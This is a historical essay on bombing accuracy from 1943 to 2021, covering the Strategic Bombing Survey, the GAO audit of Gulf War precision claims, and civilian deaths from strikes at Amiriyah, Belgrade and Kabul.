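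In 1943 Curtis LeMay, who then commanded a bomb group in England, put his best bombardiers in the leading aircraft and had everyone else release when they did. This raised average accuracy because the most skilled men aimed for the whole formation, but it also meant that the whole formation repeated their mistakes. The formula for a 90 percent chance of a hit assumes that each drop is a separate try. Two hundred bombers that aim separately, each with a 1.2 percent chance of a hit, will all miss only about 9 percent of the time. If they all follow one bombardier who misidentifies a river bend, all two hundred loads of bombs fall in the wrong place.

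Training got worse as the force grew. Before the war, the Air Corps trained a limited number of crews to a high standard on the practice range, but wartime crews had far less time to learn.

Larger bombs could destroy a target from farther away, though they were no more accurate. The standard 500-pound bomb killed people or wrecked equipment only within 60 to 90 feet. With a CEP of 1,200 feet, meaning that half the bombs fell within 1,200 feet of the aim point, the chance that one bomb lands within 90 feet of a given machine is about 0.4 percent. Crews would need roughly 590 bombs to be 90 percent sure of landing one that close, and more than 1,300 to land one within 60 feet. The bombs did not penetrate the 12-foot concrete roofs of the German submarine pens, so dropping more of them did not help.

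It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. The share of bombs in the circle rose at least fourfold between 1942 and 1944, while crews kept using the Norden sight under the same cloudy skies. By 1944 long-range American fighters had largely destroyed the German fighter force, crews had more experience, and analysts had studied what went wrong on earlier raids. By 1945 the Eighth Air Force was also bombing from much lower altitudes. Most of the gain in accuracy came from changes like these rather than from the sight itself, which Norden's publicity had credited.

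### Britain turns to cities

British crews mostly flew at night and had trouble finding their targets at all. Bomber Command had tried daylight raids on German industry early in the war but stopped because it lost too many aircraft. It then sent crews to attack oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night. Around the start of 1941, the British Chiefs of Staff advised the War Cabinet to make German synthetic oil plants the first aim for six months. In their paper, National Archives' *CAB80-25*, they added the secondary aim of lowering enemy morale, especially in industrial areas, because the weather would not allow attacks on oil every night and because some aircraft, they wrote, "will fail to find" the plants.

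In August 1941, a report by D. M. Butt, a civil servant, showed how often crews failed to find their targets. Butt had examined the photographs that crews took as they bombed in June and July. Of the aircraft that crews had recorded as attacking their target, "only one in three got within five miles", as War on the Rocks' *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn* quotes the report. The proportion was one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, and two in three over the French ports, which were closer and easier to find. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Butt counted only aircraft whose crews thought they had attacked, so the share of all the aircraft sent out was lower.

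Butt's percentages are not comparable with the American ones. His five-mile radius covers almost 700 times the area of the Americans' 1,000-foot radius, so a bomb could land in open country and still count as a success in his figures.

The RAF had begun moving towards bombing cities before Butt reported, so his findings cannot fully explain the change. Gray traces the steps in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*. In October 1940, after the Germans had bombed London, the RAF directed its crews to cause heavy destruction in large towns. On 9 July 1941, still before Butt had reported, it named Cologne, Düsseldorf and Duisburg as suitable for "area attacks on moonless nights", because they lay on water that crews could see in the dark. On 14 February 1942 it made area bombing, which means aiming at a whole district or city, its policy. It lifted the remaining restrictions and made the morale of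 German civilians, above all industrial workers, the main object.

Inaccuracy was a major reason the RAF bombed cities, since a city was the one target an average crew could find night after night. But Gray lists other causes, including losses, the weather, the wish to answer German raids in kind and the need to show the Soviet Union that Britain was fighting. For many months bombers were also Britain's only means of striking Germany. If accuracy had been the only consideration, the RAF could have sent its bombers to hunt submarines. The RAF had believed since Trenchard that bombing would break civilian morale, and this belief made the cities seem worth the crews' lives.

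New technology helped area bombing too. In *Letter, Norman Bottomley to Bomber Command, 14/2/42*, Bottomley (1942) urged Bomber Command to make full use of its new equipment for finding targets, since the Germans might need only six months to discover how it worked. Gee, a radio navigation aid, dates from this period. According to the official history published by the Government of Canada, a crew with a good Gee reading knew only that it was somewhere in a diamond three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide. This was accurate enough to bring a crew to a city but far too coarse to pick out a factory. In April 1942, 69 aircraft were sent to bomb Cologne using Gee alone. Some of the bombs hit the city and others fell as far as ten miles away.

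Accuracy still varied widely from raid to raid. The Canadian historians report that on one well-marked raid on the Ruhr, more than three-quarters of the crews' photographs showed points within three miles of the aiming point, while on a raid on Berlin only five of 468 did. The Berlin bombers still destroyed 13 industrial works and 2,115 houses. In a city that size, even bombs that missed badly usually hit homes.

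Inaccuracy was not the only reason the RAF bombed cities. By the second half of 1944 it had better navigation equipment, and part of its force returned to industrial targets with what the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged to be notable success. Yet the tonnage dropped on cities rose greatly that autumn. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from February 1942, had already told the Air Ministry that the devastation of cities was "produced deliberately" and was not a regrettable by-product of night bombing.

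In their 1942 plan, the Americans assigned precise targets by day to their own bombers and mass attacks on industrial areas by night to the RAF. They did not object to the night attacks, and they expected these attacks on skilled workers to cut German production.

### Japan and the fire raids

Hansell took command of the B-29 bombers in the Mariana Islands in 1944 and tried to apply the doctrine he had helped to write. His crews met the jet stream, winds above 25,000 feet that could add as much as 250 miles an hour to an aircraft's speed over the ground. A wind that strong carries a bomber an extra 367 feet for every second the bombardier is late. B-29s flying with the wind crossed the target too fast for the Norden bombsight, and those flying against it moved slowly within range of the anti-aircraft guns. The weather allowed visual bombing on about four days a month, and the long climb burned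 so much fuel that the aircraft carried small bomb loads. Repeated raids on one aircraft plant near Tokyo failed to destroy it.

In its report on the Pacific, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that bombers based in the Marianas had dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs before 9 March 1945, most of them from about 30,000 feet. So the precision campaign over Japan was small as well as inaccurate, and its critics judged it before it reached full strength.

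LeMay replaced Hansell in January 1945. On the night of 9 March he sent three wings of B-29s over Tokyo at 4,000 to 9,200 feet, below the jet stream, with most of their guns removed and more than twice the usual bomb load. The bombs were incendiaries, and the crews set their release gear to space them 50 feet apart. The fires burned about a quarter of the city. Correll puts the death toll at about 84,000, and other estimates exceed 100,000.

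Flying lower would have solved many of the problems with precision bombing. A bomb dropped from 9,000 feet falls for about 24 seconds, compared with 43 from high altitude, and the winds are gentler. LeMay instead used the lower altitude to drop incendiaries more densely on a district full of wooden houses.

The doctrine allowed attacks on cities, but by Hansell's account the Tactical School regarded them as a last resort if an enemy fought on after bombers had paralysed its industry. The generals turned to Japan's cities because bombing had failed to paralyse Japanese industry, and LeMay concluded that high-altitude precision bombing could not defeat Japan before the planned invasion.

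That failure made his case much easier to make, but other factors favored it too. Japanese houses were very vulnerable to the M-69, an incendiary bomb that American scientists had developed. Small workshops making military parts stood among the homes, so industry was hard to separate from housing. Officials in Washington were calling for fire raids, Arnold needed results, and planners expected terrible losses in an invasion. Americans had also become less reluctant to bomb enemy cities.

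A comparison with Europe suggests how much these other causes mattered. Over the whole war, the B-29 crews put 31 percent of their precision bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, almost the same share as the Eighth Air Force, though they bombed from 4,500 feet lower on average. Their winter raids on Japan were probably less accurate than that. American commanders in Europe had similar accuracy overall, and far worse accuracy in 1943, but they mostly kept naming factories, railway yards and oil plants as their targets. By Correll's count, they aimed less than 4 percent of their bombs at civilians, but more than a quarter of the tonnage went to railway yards, many of them inside towns, and bombs that missed a yard fell on the streets around it.

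Crews dropped both atomic bombs by daylight from high altitude with the Norden sight, as the Tactical School had taught. Measured along the ground, the Hiroshima bomb exploded 800 feet from the bridge the bombardier had aimed at, and the Nagasaki bomb exploded 1,500 feet from a Mitsubishi arms works. By the Army Air Forces' usual standard, the first bomb fell inside the target area and the second fell outside it.

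## What the official surveys measured and how they were read

In November 1944, while US bombers were still attacking Germany and Japan, the Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey on President Roosevelt's instructions to assess what the bombing had achieved. Its investigators followed the armies into Germany to reach factories and records while these still existed, and they gathered far more evidence about bombing than anyone had before. Some of that evidence strongly contradicted the promise of precision, especially the finding that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets had landed in the target area. People continued to believe the promise, largely because the investigators had set out to answer a different question.

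The chairman of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, Franklin D'Olier, ran the Prudential insurance company, and his deputy ran the bank J.P. Morgan. Other directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and Paul Nitze, a Wall Street financier. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008), the colonel who organised the Survey told Nitze he wanted people who knew nothing about air power. The Survey had a staff of 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men, and four of the staff died following the front. The staff found German war records in barns, a hen house and, twice, coffins. Several of them spent ten days questioning Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who gave them the keys to a safe holding his reports to Hitler. The Survey produced about 200 reports on Europe and more than 300 in all.

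The original purpose was to draw lessons from Europe for use against Japan, and to settle quarrels among Allied planners, such as whether to bomb railways or oil plants. So the teams asked what each set of raids had done to German output and how quickly the Germans had repaired the damage. These are some of the results in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945):

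| What investigators tracked | Before the main raids | Low point | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-bearing output at Schweinfurt | Full pre-raid level | 35% of that level, September 1943 | Back to the pre-raid level by autumn 1944 |
| Me 109 fighters accepted per month | 725, July 1943 | 357, December 1943 | German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft of all types in 1944, against 15,596 in 1942 |
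| Synthetic oil output per month | 310,000 tons, spring 1944 | 17,000 tons, September 1944 | Slight recovery, then a fraction of the old level |
| Railway freight cars loaded per week | About 900,000, August 1944 | 214,000, early March 1945 | Too much disorder for useful statistics |

German industry had a lot of spare capacity. Many factories worked a single shift, and machine tools often survived when the buildings around them collapsed. The investigators found no evidence that the raids on ball-bearing plants had a measurable effect on essential war production. The raids on oil plants had more effect because the bombers kept going back. They attacked Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it. After several raids the Germans had it partly running again within days, but from the first attack to the end of the war it averaged only 9 percent of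 capacity.

These findings partly supported the Air Corps Tactical School's theory. Bombers could cripple an economy by attacking a few industries, but doing so took enormous tonnages and repeated raids, not the few accurate strikes the theory had suggested.

The investigators also interviewed a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany about morale. The raids had made Germans lose faith in victory and in their leaders, and the Survey concluded that they would have voted to leave the war if they could. But they generally kept working. The uprising that Douhet had predicted never came, and people living under a police state had no safe way to make demands.

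### How airmen, critics and historians used it

Overall, the Survey concluded that Allied air power had been "decisive" in western Europe, though in hindsight commanders might have used it better. Both airmen and critics could quote the Survey, the airmen for this verdict and the critics for its chapters on ball bearings and aircraft plants. Carl Spaatz supposedly refused to read it at all, but in 1987 the Air Force's own university reprinted the summary reports for their lessons on the "successful employment of air power", and the reprint had reached its seventh printing by 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which the Air Force's main booster association publishes, complains that critics such as Stephen Budiansky have used the same data to condemn strategic bombing. The historian Thomas Hughes objected that the Survey credited the heavy bombers with damage that fighter-bombers had done to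 the railways.

Electricity shows how a bad result could become an argument for trying again. Allied planners had left German power stations alone, partly because they thought the grid could reroute power around any damage. The Survey's staff found that they had been wrong. The grid was close to its limits throughout the war, and the loss of 95 stations would have removed more than half of Germany's generating capacity. Hansell later calculated that 35,000 to 48,000 tons of bombs could have shut down two-thirds of it for at least six months. On this reading the doctrine had been right and the planners had merely picked the wrong targets. (His calculation may be correct, but nobody can test it.)

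The Survey also warned that air power "had not yet reached maturity", so conclusions drawn from Europe might not hold elsewhere. This caution was sensible because the weapon was changing fast, but it also gave anyone with a newer weapon a reason to set the old results aside.

The Survey's Pacific report, ready in June 1946, concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Nitze had reached much the same view before the war ended, when he proposed forcing a surrender by bombing railways and other links, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff blocked the plan. According to the magazine, the sudden end of the war left him without data to prove his theory, and he put it in the report anyway. Thirty years later Nitze said that Truman had made "the only possible decision". By then critics of the atomic bombings regularly cited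 the report's conclusion, and in 1994 it contributed to the dispute over the Smithsonian museum's plan to exhibit the bomber that attacked Hiroshima.

Britain's survey was much smaller. Churchill objected to the manpower a large one would need, and the British Bombing Survey Unit relied heavily on evidence the Americans had collected. Its scientific director, Solly Zuckerman, had championed the bombing of railways before the Normandy landings. The unit's overall report credited attacks on transport with doing the most to bring down the German economy, and area bombing of cities with much less. The American evidence supports Zuckerman on railways, but like Nitze he was helping to judge a policy he had argued for. The public could not buy the British report until 1998. Arthur Harris's official account of Bomber Command's war, which the RAF had kept secret as too technical to release, was not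 published until 1995.

### Where the dead appear

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted civilian deaths and discussed them near the end of its European summary, in a section that begins "A word should perhaps be added". German officials had recorded 250,253 people killed between January 1943 and January 1945, including foreigners and soldiers in the bombed cities. The Survey's investigators checked this figure against city records, judged it too low, and put the total for the whole war at a minimum of 305,000 killed and 780,000 wounded. Most later estimates of the deaths are higher, from about 350,000 to 600,000. The Survey's report on the Pacific war put civilian deaths in Japan at about 330,000, including those from the atomic bombs.

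These figures allow a rough check on the pre-war British assumption of fifty casualties per ton of bombs. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons on Germany in 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944. Even if those bombs had caused all 1,085,000 deaths and injuries, the rate would be 1.7 casualties per ton, and counting the bombs from the rest of the war would lower it further.

But the totals cannot show whether precision bombing spared civilians. The European summary does not separate deaths in raids on factories from deaths in raids on cities, or people killed by bombs that missed from people killed beside targets that crews hit. The investigators were more interested in how well German civil defence had worked. They reported that Germany's strong concrete bunkers had room for only about eight million people, that casualties in basements were heavy, and that incendiaries destroyed four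 to five times as much per ton as explosives. In Japan, they similarly found that train passengers beside open windows had suffered more from radiation, while those beside closed windows had suffered more from flying glass.

The survey asked readers to keep its accuracy figure in mind when considering bomb tonnages, because the air forces had to carry far more bombs than ever hit German installations. It presented the misses as wasted effort and did not count how many had fallen on houses.

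### Was the American campaign precise?

*The Paradox of Precision*, a modern paper by Chrimicles in West Point's online collection, uses the Survey's data to defend American bombing. Chrimicles sorted the Survey's records of individual missions by bomb load, counting a mission that carried any incendiaries as area bombing and one that carried only high explosive as precision bombing. By this rule, about 69 percent of the American bombs dropped in Europe counted as precision bombing, and the proportion changed little during the war. Chrimicles concludes that the Americans did not drift from precision to area bombing, and attributes this to a national culture that valued efficiency, technology and moral restraint.

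The rule uses the bomb load as a stand-in for the commander's aim, because air forces often used incendiaries to burn built-up areas. It misclassifies raids in both directions. A raid on a single factory counts as area bombing if some of the aircraft carried incendiaries, which is why Chrimicles thinks the method may overstate area bombing. The rule also counts a raid as precision bombing when aircraft dropped high explosive through cloud, by radar, on a railway yard inside a town.

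Classifying the bombing by stated aim or bomb load leaves out where the bombs fell, which makes a large difference. By Correll's count, over 96 percent of the American effort had a stated aim other than hitting civilians. Judged by bomb load, the precision share is 69 percent. If a fifth of those precision bombs landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, as the Survey found overall, only about 14 percent of all the bombs were both precision and on target. The datasets don't match exactly, and a bomb that landed farther away could still hit a large factory. All three figures can be true of the same campaign, but the last would matter most to someone living next to a railway yard. In Chrimicles's data, about 405,000 tons of American bombs, 38 percent of the total, went to transport targets. At the Survey's average accuracy, about 320,000 of those tons would have fallen more than 1,000 feet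 from the aiming point.

Chrimicles makes a good case against the idea that poor accuracy forced the Americans into area bombing in Europe. The argument that national culture restrained them is weaker. If culture kept American bombers aimed at factories in Germany, it should have done the same in Japan, where the same service burned Tokyo.

Chrimicles also examined thousands of wartime newspaper articles and found that the American press consistently wrote about precision bombing, as the air forces practised it. Reporters described what the crews had aimed at, and readers at home had no way to find out where the bombs had landed.

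### The Gulf War audit

After the 1991 war with Iraq, the Defense Department told Congress that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by the F-117, an aircraft built to evade radar, had hit their targets. Texas Instruments advertised its newest laser guidance system with the phrase "one target, one bomb". Senator David Pryor and Representative John Dingell asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check claims like these before Congress paid for more such weapons.

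GAO's auditors worked from July 1992 to December 1995. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) was a short public summary of their secret report, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) released most of the evidence. The auditors combined an Air Force research group's record of strikes on 862 numbered targets with wartime damage reports by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and interviewed 108 pilots. The damage reports covered only 357 of the targets. Several types of aircraft had often bombed a target before anyone assessed it, so the auditors could not tell which bomb had done the damage.

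The auditors had better evidence for the F-117, because its wing kept a database based on cockpit video. The wing had reported 1,677 hits. The auditors found that 535 of these, almost a third, either lacked clear video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases there was no video at all. One credited hit carried the remark "Hit on wrong bunker". Another 360 hits had a recorded miss distance, which averaged 43 feet and reached about 540 feet. In peacetime training the wing had treated anything more than 3 feet from the aiming point as a gross error. During the war its officers credited a hit when they judged that the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, though the Air Force's published account of the war claimed that a bomb that struck the right building in the wrong spot counted as a miss.

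If all the doubtful hits were misses, the F-117 hit with 55 percent of the bombs it dropped, and if they were all genuine, with 80 percent. The auditors then allowed for strikes in which the pilot never released a bomb, mostly because of bad weather:

| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped bombs that hit | 55% | 80% |
| Planned strikes in which the pilot dropped a bomb | 75% | 75% |
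| Planned strikes that hit (the two multiplied) | 41% | 60% |

The well-known comparison of "41 to 60 percent" with the claimed 80 percent mixes two measures, since the first is a share of planned strikes and the second a share of bombs dropped. GAO encouraged the confusion by calling both of them hit rates in the letter at the front of its report. A general planning a raid needs the lower range, because a cancelled strike leaves the target standing. The figures for dropped bombs matter more for people on the ground, who are not harmed by bombs that an aircraft carries back.

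The auditors also found that each target that the damage reports rated as successfully destroyed had received on average 11 tons of guided bombs and missiles and 44 tons of unguided ones. These averages are not a fair test of the claim of one bomb per target, because a numbered "target" could be a whole airfield with many aiming points. A fairer test was a sample of 20 targets with a single aiming point each, such as a bridge or a bunker. Each received at least two of the newest laser-guided bombs, and the average was four. Some of these bombs were unnecessary. At Tallil airfield at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, though cockpit video showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage. Planners had sent more aircraft because that information had not reached them or they had misunderstood it.

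Crews faced many of the same problems as bombardiers in 1943. After early losses to guns and short-range missiles, commanders banned most low-level attacks, and aircraft then dropped most bombs from above 12,000 to 15,000 feet. The number of aircraft lost or damaged fell from 6.2 a day in the first five days to about 1.5. But pilots could be seven miles from the target when they aimed, and some told the auditors that they couldn't tell a tank from a truck or see whether someone had already hit it. Clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the war's 43 days. Manufacturers had said their sensors worked in any weather, but cloud, rain, smoke, dust and even humid air degraded the infrared, television and laser systems needed for guided weapons. In bad weather crews could still aim by radar, but only with unguided bombs, which made up 92 percent of what they dropped over the whole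 war.

### The replies

The Defense Department did not dispute the auditors' conclusions. It partly agreed with their recommendations and pointed to future improvements in sensors and weapons. The armed services were already planning to buy satellite-guided bombs, which do not need a clear view of the target. In a comment on a draft, the department accepted that the auditors had corrected "exaggerated information" about the F-117 in the department's own report to Congress, but added that two hits for every five bombs dropped was still an enormous advance on earlier wars. That figure understated the F-117's accuracy, because the 41 percent hit rate included strikes in which the aircraft dropped no bombs.

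The Air Force's supporters objected more strongly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) argued that the comparisons were unfair because commanders had saved precision weapons for the hardest and most important targets. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, complained that the auditors had averaged all the strikes between one damage report and the next, combining early strikes against strong defences with later ones. The magazine put the real average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, compared with 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam.

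Much of this is right. If guided bombs went to the most difficult targets, their average results don't show much about how they compare with unguided bombs, and the auditors admitted that the relative contribution of guided weapons was unknowable. Their advice to reconsider buying so many of them therefore had little evidence behind it. Their comparison of two aircraft has a similar flaw. On 49 targets both had attacked, crews of the older F-111F reported hits in 85 percent of their strikes and F-117 crews in 80 percent. But the F-111F dropped about 2.1 bombs per strike and the F-117 about 1.1, and a strike counted as a hit if one bomb hit. If each bomb's chance of hitting was independent of the others, the F-111F's bombs hit about 59 percent of the time and the F-117's about 76 percent.

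The historical comparison also holds up, at least roughly. At the Survey's average accuracy for the Second World War, bombers would have needed about 5,300 bombs for a 90 percent chance of one hit on a 60-by-100-foot building. It hardly matters to that comparison whether the Gulf War figure was 2.2 or four.

None of these replies answers the F-117 audit, which compared the Air Force's public claims with its own records and did not depend on how anyone averaged the results. The magazine also wrote that precision "makes it possible to avoid civilian casualties", but gave no figures for how many the war had caused.

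### Film first, audit later

The delay mattered more after the Gulf War than after the Second World War, when the Survey finished its European summary within five months of Germany's surrender. In April 1991 Air Force generals were already telling Congress about the F-117's success. One example was a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where a daylight raid by 56 F-16s with unguided bombs had done little. General Buster Glosson testified that F-117s then destroyed three of its four reactors in a single night. The auditors found that F-117s had returned on seven more nights and dropped another 66 bombs. They also found that near the end of the war intelligence analysts still recommended further strikes if the aim was to eliminate the site completely.

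By the time Congress and the public could read that, the government had acted on the earlier accounts. In 1993 the Pentagon's main review of its forces cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in Iraq as a reason for its recommendations on what to buy. By 1996 the armed services had bought or were buying more than 300,000 guided weapons, at a cost of over $58 billion. When the audit appeared, some newspapers exaggerated the weapons' failures. The *Arizona Daily Star* announced that smart weapons had "flunked", which the auditors had not said.

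The audit could not have corrected the promise to reduce civilian harm even if it had come out in 1991, because none of GAO's six objectives concerned civilian deaths. Congress had asked about weapons, costs and whether the campaign met its military goals. GAO classed a target as a success if damage reports showed that it needed no further attack. By that measure, destroying the wrong kind of building, such as the Amiriyah bunker where families were sheltering, could count as a success. When the auditors wrote that the air campaign had "incurred minimal casualties", they meant casualties on the attacking side.

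The Defense Department's formal reply of March 1996 opened by quoting President Bush, who had called the air strikes "the most effective, yet humane, in the history of warfare". The auditors published eight comments on the reply, about munitions, sensors and damage assessment, but did not challenge the word "humane".

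## When the weapon hits the wrong target

On 3 April 1965, 79 American fighter-bombers dropped 638 bombs on the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam without bringing it down. *The Problem with "Precision"* (Long, 2012), a paper by an Air Force officer, reports that traffic was still crossing the bridge seven years and 869 sorties later. Guided bombs were more effective, and on 10 June 1972 American crews used them to destroy the turbines and generators of the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant.

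Guided weapons still miss sometimes. In February 1991 British aircraft dropped laser-guided bombs on a bridge at Falluja, in Iraq. The pilots flew along the river so that a faulty bomb would fall into the water. Two faulty bombs did, but a third veered into the town and hit a market. Local residents spoke of some 200 dead, according to *The Means and Methods of Attack*, a study by the human rights organisation Middle East Watch. But such malfunctions now account for few incidents of civilian harm. Larry Lewis, who spent years studying civilian casualties for the US military, reviewed the evidence in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). He found that malfunctions harm civilians much less often than attacks on real enemies that also hit people nearby, or attacks on civilians whom soldiers mistook for enemies.

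A strike can go wrong if any of several people makes a mistake. One person concludes from a phone intercept, an informant or hours of drone video that a place or person is a military target. Another works out the coordinates, others look for civilians nearby, and an officer approves the attack. A guided bomb flies to the coordinates it is given, even if one of these people was wrong.

### Who was in the Amiriyah shelter

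At about 4:30 in the morning on 13 February 1991, two laser-guided bombs hit the Amiriyah building in western Baghdad. One struck an air vent and weakened the structure, and the other broke through the roof and exploded inside. Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly told reporters that day, "We bombed it very accurately" (Middle East Watch, *The Bombing of Iraqi Cities*, 1991).

American planners had reasons to think the building was a command post. They had intercepted military communications from it and had seen military vehicles outside, barbed wire around it and camouflage paint on the roof. They also knew that Iraq had built it as an air-raid shelter in the 1980s, but not that hundreds of people were sleeping there.

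Middle East Watch interviewed Fawzi Muhtasseb, whose family began using the shelter two or three days after the bombing of Baghdad started. He and the other men soon stopped staying there, to give the women and children more privacy. He took his family there at about five in the afternoon, and they came home at about seven the next morning. His wife and all five of his children died in the attack. An analyst with photographs taken at midday could therefore have seen the trucks and missed the families.

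Muhtasseb never noticed any military use of the building. A command post might have shared it without the families knowing, so his account and the American one do not strictly conflict. Brigadier General Richard Neal, the US spokesman in Riyadh, said he could not explain why civilians were inside, and he denied that the attack was a mistake. Middle East Watch replied that under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions a civilian shelter loses its protection only after a warning. The United States had not ratified the protocol, though it accepted many of its rules as customary law. A warning would have let the officers and their radios escape too, but the families would have lived. (Middle East Watch later put the dead at 200 to 300. Iraqi officials had said 310, some 130 of them children.)

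### The wrong building in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's campaign over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs hit the coordinates planners had given them, but those coordinates were wrong. The planners had meant to destroy the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military.

In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), George Tenet, director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the agency had the directorate's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but that none of the three maps it consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position with techniques that the US military teaches soldiers for locating distant points on land. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that the officer compared the sequence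 of house numbers on a parallel street. The estimate was off by about 300 metres (roughly 980 feet), the distance between the supply office and the embassy. A wartime bomber crew that missed by that much would still have put its bombs inside the official target area.

The officer's guess then went through several reviews. CIA staff discussed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. Reviewers at the military's European headquarters and in Washington checked the coordinates against a database, but an analyst had already entered the same coordinates there, which Tenet called a "circular" process. Staff also checked whether any embassy, hospital or school stood nearby, but every database they used still listed the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new embassy several times, but nobody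 consulted them.

Several checks gave little more protection than one because they relied on the same records. Suppose each of three reviewers catches nine out of ten wrong locations. If they work independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three, but if they rely on the same records and so miss the same errors, one in ten does.

A CIA officer with no part in the operation remembered that the directorate stood a block away from the targeted building, and on 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. On 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's list and called again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Naples understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate. The Chinese government did not accept the American account. The account came from the agency responsible for the mistake, but the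 staff of the House intelligence committee had interviewed the officers and read the original documents. At that stage the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, also thought the calls had been a simple miscommunication. At the hearing, he asked whether smart bombs without good intelligence were just "dumb bombs".

### Iraqi leaders and their telephones

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces tried to kill Iraqi leaders by locating their satellite phones, and had to strike before the leaders moved on. *Off Target*, which Human Rights Watch published that December, is the main independent study of these attacks. Lewis cites its judgements that strikes the US military had planned in advance were relatively effective at sparing civilians, and that the main worry was the hurried attacks on leaders in cities.

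Locating a phone is less precise than guiding a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite phone can be located only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, which is roughly a hundred homes if each house and yard takes up 300 square metres. A bomb with a CEP of 10 metres can destroy nearly any one of them, but the phone signal does not show which one the phone is in. Other intelligence can narrow the choice if it is correct and arrives in time. Even then, the leader may have left, or lent the phone to somebody else.

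Lewis could find no Defense Department assessment of civilian casualties from the invasion, so the military had little evidence of its own to learn from. Hurried strikes later became the norm. In the war against the Islamic State (ISIS), which American aircraft began bombing in Iraq and Syria in 2014, the vast majority of strikes were "dynamic", meaning officers found and attacked the target within minutes or hours.

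### Eight hours of video in Kabul

In Kabul, by contrast, American officers had plenty of time. A bombing at the city's airport killed 13 Americans in August 2021, and three days later a strike cell in Qatar was looking for the next attacker. Over eight hours its members made a series of assumptions about one driver, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan civilian casualties*. They then killed him and nine members of his family as he pulled into his home. He was an aid worker, though American officials said at first that the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives.

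*"Mistakes" in War* (2024), a law article co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, lists what the watchers had found suspicious about him. He had loaded a package "gingerly", stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and driven through a gate that someone opened and shut. The military's investigators blamed "confirmation bias", the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs.

As an invented example, suppose watchers start with a 1 percent estimate that a car is carrying a bomb. If ordinary drivers load packages and pass through gates as often as bombers do, the estimate should stay at 1 percent however long they watch. But if the watchers assume that bombers do these things three times as often, five such sightings raise the estimate to about 71 percent. Longer surveillance then makes the mistake more likely, because the watchers see more ordinary behavior they can misread.

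Analysts in an earlier case discounted evidence against a strike. In September 2015 American aircraft hit two homes in Mosul and killed four civilians, partly because analysts had seen up to seven men outside and a gate that opened for arriving cars. Nobody had seen a weapon. The reviewers noted that ISIS fighters often kept their weapons out of sight, so this would not have seemed unusual to analysts. Still, the absence of visible weapons should have weakened the case for the strike at least a little if seeing them would have strengthened it.

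Nobody faced punishment for the Kabul strike, as PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* reported.

### Which faults do the most harm

Two bodies of research have tried to find out how common these mistakes are. The first large study was the Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), led by Sarah Sewall of Harvard, with Lewis as lead analyst. Generals David Petraeus and Stanley McChrystal had backed an independent review because bombing and shooting accidents in Afghanistan kept recurring. Lewis later said, in a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, that between 2006 and 2009 the military would investigate an incident, change its guidance, promise that it would not happen again, and then see it happen again. The team visited Afghanistan twice in 2010, interviewed commanders,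 officials and aid groups, and analysed the military's incident records. It warned that some of the data were of mixed quality and some did not exist.

In his 2013 summary of four years of such work, Lewis concludes that misidentification was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, though he gives no percentage. Soldiers often believed they were defending themselves, for example when they shot at a driver who ignored a signal to stop, or when aircraft attacked men digging beside a road. He adds that the military had put far more effort into reducing collateral damage than into preventing misidentification. His conclusion covers gunfire at checkpoints as well as bombs, so it doesn't establish that misidentification was the main cause of civilian deaths from air attacks.

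Lewis also studied drones, which can watch a target for hours before firing an accurate missile. Using military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011, he found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by other aircraft (Common Dreams, 2013). President Obama said in 2013 that conventional air power was less precise than drones. The difference in casualties may partly reflect the kinds of target that drones attacked, but missile accuracy can hardly explain it.

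Sewall describes a smaller attempt that Air Force analysts made in 2009. They matched 25 incidents that Human Rights Watch had documented to 64 American airstrikes. Attacks on buildings had caused civilian casualties noticeably more often than other strikes, presumably because the attackers couldn't see who was inside.

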